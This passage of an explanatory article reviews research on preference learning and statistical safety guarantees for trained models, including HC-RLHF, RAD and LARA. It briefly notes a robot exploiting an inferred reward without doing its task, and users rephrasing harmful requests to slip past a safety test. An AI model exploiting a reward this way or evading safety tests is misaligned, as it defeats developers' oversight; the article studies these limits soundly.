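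Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They recorded robots that succeeded about half the time, cut the recordings into 64-step segments, and compared the segments in pairs. The main competing method was P-IQL, which learns a reward function from the same preferences and then applies implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm for recorded data.

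Contrastive preference learning did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policies received object positions directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison. When the policies worked from camera images, it beat P-IQL on four tasks if the researchers compared every segment with every other; otherwise, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks. The clearest gains were in model size and training time. Learning from images, contrastive preference learning used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for P-IQL.

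Hejna and colleagues generated the MetaWorld preferences from the regret model itself, not from people, and estimated the regret with an expert agent that always succeeded. The results therefore cannot show that the method suits real people. The comparison with P-IQL is still informative, because an advantage is a helpful reward to learn from and P-IQL should have benefited from that too.

For that, Hejna and colleagues used existing human judgements of two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker, with only 100 or 500 preferences per dataset. They first trained a model to predict the human choices, then used it to label many more comparisons. The table gives average scores (higher is better) and includes the Preference Transformer, which learns a more elaborate reward model.

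| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

Contrastive preference learning won clearly on one dataset and lost badly on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences behind the bad result did not follow regret, because they came from one person applying rules planned in advance. If so, the result shows how much the method depends on an accurate preference model.

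### Criticism and extensions since 2025

The most direct criticism is that the method ignores who produced the behaviour. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that an action's optimal advantage is the wrong measure of regret because it assumes the agent will act optimally afterwards. They instead measure regret by what the agent that took the action would go on to achieve. Suppose a motorway is the fastest route for a good driver, but a poor driver always misses the exit and does better on back roads. Someone who watches both will prefer the motorway for the good driver and the back roads for the poor one. An algorithm that assumes both drive optimally can explain these conflicting preferences only as the result of luck.

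Cho and colleagues' remedy is to label each segment with the policy that produced it. The learned policy then moves towards the policies behind preferred segments and away from those behind rejected ones. If the algorithm does not look ahead, the method reduces to contrastive preference learning. They reran the six MetaWorld tasks with four kinds of dataset, which gave 24 combinations. Contrastive preference learning had a lower average success rate than P-IQL in 23 of them. The new method beat contrastive preference learning in 22 and P-IQL in 14.

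These results are much worse for contrastive preference learning than the 2023 results, perhaps partly because Cho and colleagues used a simpler estimate of regret, which they say may have produced noisier labels. All the methods used the same labels, though, so the original advantage over P-IQL looks fragile. The conceptual objection is partly about the word "regret", which Knox had defined in terms of optimal behaviour from the start, but it also raises the same practical question as Dandekar's work on annotators' beliefs, which is what people expect the agent to do next.

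Other researchers have used contrastive preference learning as a component. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) added a constraint based on labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe, again without training a reward model. In two simulated driving tasks with human feedback, people judged 85% of the resulting behaviour safe, compared with 77% for ordinary contrastive preference learning trained on overall preferences. The evaluation used only ten drives per method for each of three training runs.

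Daniel Brown, the former PeARL student who led T-REX, now works at the University of Utah. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, describe partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models. They studied crowds whose members have different goals but all want to avoid the same dangers. A single reward model trained on such a crowd's preferences can learn the majority's goals along with the shared caution, so Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills from the preferences, with contrastive preference learning as one option. A second policy then combines these skills to do new tasks. This greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in simulation, even though the new task's reward did not include safety.

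### Doing without the formula, or asking for more

Niekum's group has since tried two other approaches. One, *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), led by Will Schwarzer of UMass, does not assume any formula for how people behave. It trains a network on many tasks where the reward is already known, so that the network learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, even if that behaviour is clumsy or consists only of gestures. In a MetaWorld task where a robot arm must pick up an object and move it, the network was given examples of an arm only reaching towards the target. Robots trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards, while imitation methods made no progress.

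Schwarzer and colleagues also proved that, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method approaches the best performance that the behaviour allows. It needs a large dataset, and the people or agents in deployment must behave like those in training. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 scored situations each. Scripted arms made the gestures, so the experiments do not show how much data real people's behaviour would require. When the scored situations did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

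In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) keep the usual formula but also ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. Yaswanth Chittepu, Niekum's student at Amherst, led the project with collaborators in Austin. An ordinary comparison records that someone prefers response A to B, but not by how much. If the annotator says the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, a modified version of DPO trains the model to put a wider gap between A and B than between C and D.

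The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, deriving the extra answers from scores in an existing dataset. With randomly chosen pairs of preferences, a larger reward model scored the new model's responses above those of ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time. A version that used the numerical score gaps reached 61.3%, so asking only which preference was stronger lost little. When GPT-4.1-mini answered the extra question instead, the two figures were 62.2% and 56.9%.

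The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs. Giving weak preferences as much weight as strong ones raised the model's accuracy at predicting which response people would favour from about 71% to 80%, but its own responses won only 57.8% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues think the model learned noisy, marginal preferences at the expense of clear ones. They expect people to find these comparisons easier than numerical ratings, but have not yet tried them with human annotators.

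## Can a trained language model come with a statistical guarantee of safety?

A better preference model makes the learned objective more accurate, but a developer still has to decide whether the finished system is safe enough to release. Niekum had wanted probabilistic guarantees for that decision since his time in Austin. His group first developed them for robots that learn from demonstrations, and extended the idea to language models in 2025. The guarantee is real, but it covers much less than most people would mean by a safe chatbot.

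### Testing robots

When a robot learns from demonstrations, nobody can directly measure how well it does, because the true reward function is unknown. Brown and Niekum (2017) addressed this problem in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm samples reward functions that could explain the demonstrations, choosing likelier ones more often. For each one, it calculates how far the robot's policy falls short of the best possible policy. It then reports an upper limit on this shortfall. With 95% confidence, the policy stays within that limit under at least 95% of the plausible reward functions, weighted by probability.

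In random grid worlds, this method gave as tight a limit with one demonstration as an earlier theoretical bound would have given with 23,146. In a driving simulator, again with one demonstration, it correctly ranked a careful policy above one that ignored other cars, and ranked a policy that tried to hit them last. But Brown and Niekum assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. The method also often underestimated the loss when the demonstrations were noisy and it treated them as nearly perfect.

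In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) asked instead whether a robot's policy is optimal by the human tester's standards. They wanted a short test that any robot could take, like a driving test. On a small island grid, two questions were enough. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk on land than enter the water. A robot that answers both correctly is provably aligned everywhere on that grid, as long as it acts optimally for some reward function built from the same features as the tester's.

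The certificate is much weaker without those assumptions. If the tester can only ask which action the robot would take in a given state, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently next time. In a driving simulator with an artificial human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. Language models are even harder to verify, because nobody has a short list of features that determines whether a response is good.

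### The Seldonian framework

The language-model work builds on another line of research from Amherst, which asks the user only to define what counts as bad behaviour. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed that the user should supply a measure g, which is above zero when behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. The designer of the algorithm then has to make sure that

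Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the solution it returns. They named such algorithms Seldonian after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. One of their examples predicts university grades from entrance exams, using records of 43,303 students. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

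Thomas and colleagues stated that this does not give a machine human values or address harms the user never considered. Andrew Barto, Niekum's former supervisor, was a co-author. Niekum co-wrote a 2022 paper on Seldonian fairness guarantees with Thomas and Blossom Metevier.

### How HC-RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applied the framework to language models. Yaswanth Chittepu and Metevier led the work as equal contributors, and Niekum and Thomas supervised it jointly. Their method, HC-RLHF, extends Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023.

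RLHF usually trains one reward model to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, although the two conflict when somebody asks for help with something dangerous. Safe RLHF asks annotators separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness answers train a reward model, and the harmfulness answers train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Safe RLHF then trains the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit, τ, but doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets that limit.

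HC-RLHF keeps the two models and adds a test. It first splits the available prompts into a training set and a safety set, and it doesn't use the safety set until the end.

Training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit. The algorithm checks the model against the training prompts again and again, so a model can come to look safer on them than it would on new ones. HC-RLHF therefore requires

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

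K depends on the required confidence, the size of each training batch and the size of the safety set. Chittepu and Metevier's team chose settings that make this margin more than twice as wide as the one in the final test. The algorithm enforces the limit with an adjustable penalty on cost. The penalty rises while the model is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Finally, the trained model answers the prompts in the safety set and the cost model scores its answers. From m scores, the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the model's true average cost using Student's t-test:

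upper bound = sample mean + t × sample standard deviation / √m.

Here t is the 1 − δ quantile of the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. It is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. If the bound is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model or collect more data.

In an invented example, a model has a mean cost of −0.10 on the safety set, with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the true mean is no higher than 0. With 1,000 test samples, the upper bound is −0.10 + 0.05 = −0.05, so the model passes. With 100 samples and the same mean and standard deviation, the bound is −0.10 + 0.17 = +0.07, so the algorithm withholds the model. The model may still be safe, but showing that would have taken about 275 samples.

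The guarantee holds because the algorithm can release a model that breaks the limit only if the upper bound falls below the true average, and the t-test keeps the probability of that to at most δ. Returning "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition.

This probability describes the whole procedure. With δ = 0.1, a developer who repeated the procedure many times with fresh data would release an unsafe model in at most one run in ten. This does not mean that nine out of ten released models are safe, because if training produced only unsafe models, the few that passed the test would all be unsafe.

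### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three models, with a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. They ran the procedure 30 times on resampled datasets of 1,000 prompts. Every model passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. Thirty runs without a failure are just enough to suggest a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, if the runs were independent, which resampling does not quite ensure. Because every model passed, the experiment did not show the test rejecting an unsafe one.

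A second experiment made the task harder by lowering the limit. The researchers used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test, and tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF produced a safe model every time, whereas Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest limits. They ran each setting only once, so the results don't show how often Safe RLHF misses its target.

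The trained cost model classified at least 97% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe for each of the three language models. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher 70% of the time for Llama3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge on 100 new prompts, and its judgments favoured HC-RLHF too.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Tie | Safe RLHF wins |
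|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

No human judges took part, and with only 100 prompts, the harmlessness margins are close to what chance could produce. The gains in helpfulness are larger but harder to explain, because a stricter safety limit cannot raise the highest reward a model can reach. They probably come from another difference in how the two methods train models. The safety test itself does not improve a model, and a developer could apply it just as well to one trained with Safe RLHF.

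### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns average cost, so a model that meets it can still produce a rare disastrous response. If 999 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 500, the average is about −0.5, which is below a limit of 0.

The cost comes from a learned model, so any mistakes that model makes about harm carry over to the guarantee. A limit of 0 also has no fixed meaning in terms of harm, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model with the standard preference formula, which leaves an unknown constant in costs, as it does in rewards. HC-RLHF omits the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to push costs above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. A developer would therefore need to check what responses near the limit look like.

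The guarantee also assumes that users will send prompts like those in the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that language changes and that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and they leave this problem to future work. This gap is serious for a public chatbot because people who want to misuse it will look for prompts that the test missed. The guarantee also no longer holds if a developer keeps adjusting a rejected model and retesting it on the same prompts until it passes, because an unsafe model may eventually pass by luck.

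The t-test is itself an approximation. It is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution. The authors reply that this is reasonable for large samples, and they used 4,000. For developers who want to avoid the assumption, they offer Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution as long as the costs stay within a known range from a to b:

upper bound = sample mean + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

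This is much more demanding than the t-test. If costs in the invented example could range from −5 to 5, the bound with 1,000 samples would be about +0.29, so the model would fail. Passing would require roughly 15,000 samples, compared with 275 under the t-test.

### Looking beyond the average

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, March 2026) introduced RAD, the group's own method for addressing the problem of averages. RAD compares the whole range of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model, usually the one from before RLHF. Ideally, the new model should score no higher at any percentile, so that its median response is no more harmful than the reference model's median response, its worst 1% no more harmful than the reference model's worst 1%, and so on. Developers can give more weight to the worst percentiles if they care most about rare harms.

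On Qwen2.5-3B, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe according to the cost model. Five of RAD's seven versions did better, and the best, which counts only the most harmful part of the range, reached 97%. As designed, that version had a lower cost than Safe RLHF among its worst responses but a higher average cost. It also scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged its responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's 29% of the time, more harmful 25% of the time, and tied the rest of the time.

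Unlike HC-RLHF, RAD has no held-out test, so it does not provide a certificate. Its training constraint also adds up the percentiles where the new model is better without subtracting those where it is worse. The promised reduction in risk therefore holds in full only if the new model is not worse at any percentile. Chittepu and colleagues say this is typically close to true by the end of training.

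### Making a policy easier to test

In the invented example, the model with 100 samples failed for lack of evidence. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, address this kind of problem by training a policy so that a short test reveals more about it. The agent earns its usual reward but loses points when an evaluator mispredicts its performance:

objective = expected return − β × (squared prediction error).

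A larger β puts more weight on predictability. The evaluator is a neural network that uses the agent's performance in a few short trial scenarios to predict how the agent would do from any starting point.

Deshmukh and colleagues proved that raising β with a fixed evaluator can never increase the agent's return and may reduce it, because the agent may avoid good behaviour that is hard to predict. In their experiments, training the evaluator alongside the agent largely removed this loss. On three simulated movement tasks, the agents achieved between 99.9% and 105% of the return of ordinary agents. The average prediction error on a reaching task was 13.9, compared with 35.3 for the best standard method of estimating an ordinary agent's performance. The improvement was smaller on a running task, and on a third task one standard method was slightly more accurate.

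The trial scenarios added less than 1% to the data collected during training. In a navigation task, the method still worked when the trials took place in an open field but the real environment had obstacles. So far, the researchers have tested it only on games and simulated control. More accurate predictions are not a guarantee, and the researchers leave the use of such trials to certify systems for deployment to future work.

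### Changing the limit without retraining

HC-RLHF and RAD both have to retrain the language model whenever a developer wants a different safety limit. LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, presented in July 2026, leaves the model unchanged and chooses among its responses. In the simplest version, the model writes 20 responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest

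reward − λ × cost.

Suppose one response has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. The first scores higher when λ = 0, but when λ = 0.6 the scores are 2.6 and 3.6, so the second, safer response scores higher.

Developers usually set a penalty like λ by hand. LARA calculates it from a calibration set, which in the experiments contained 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Raising λ never increases the expected cost, so a simple search finds the smallest penalty that meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the estimated penalty is probably close to the ideal one. This theory applies to choosing among complete responses, and they describe the same penalty as a heuristic for methods that steer the model token by token.

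For Llama3.2-3B with a cost limit of −4, LARA set the penalty at about 0.6, which lowered the average cost from −3.50 to −4.13. No penalty could meet a limit of −5, because the method only selects among responses the model already generates. Choosing among 20 responses gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that left the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better overall. Like Safe RLHF, LARA controls only the expected cost, and it has no final test for deciding whether to withhold a model.

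Those results come from specialised reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o-mini does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. If they are right, HC-RLHF's separate wins on helpfulness and harmlessness may partly reflect a single impression of quality, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge there too.
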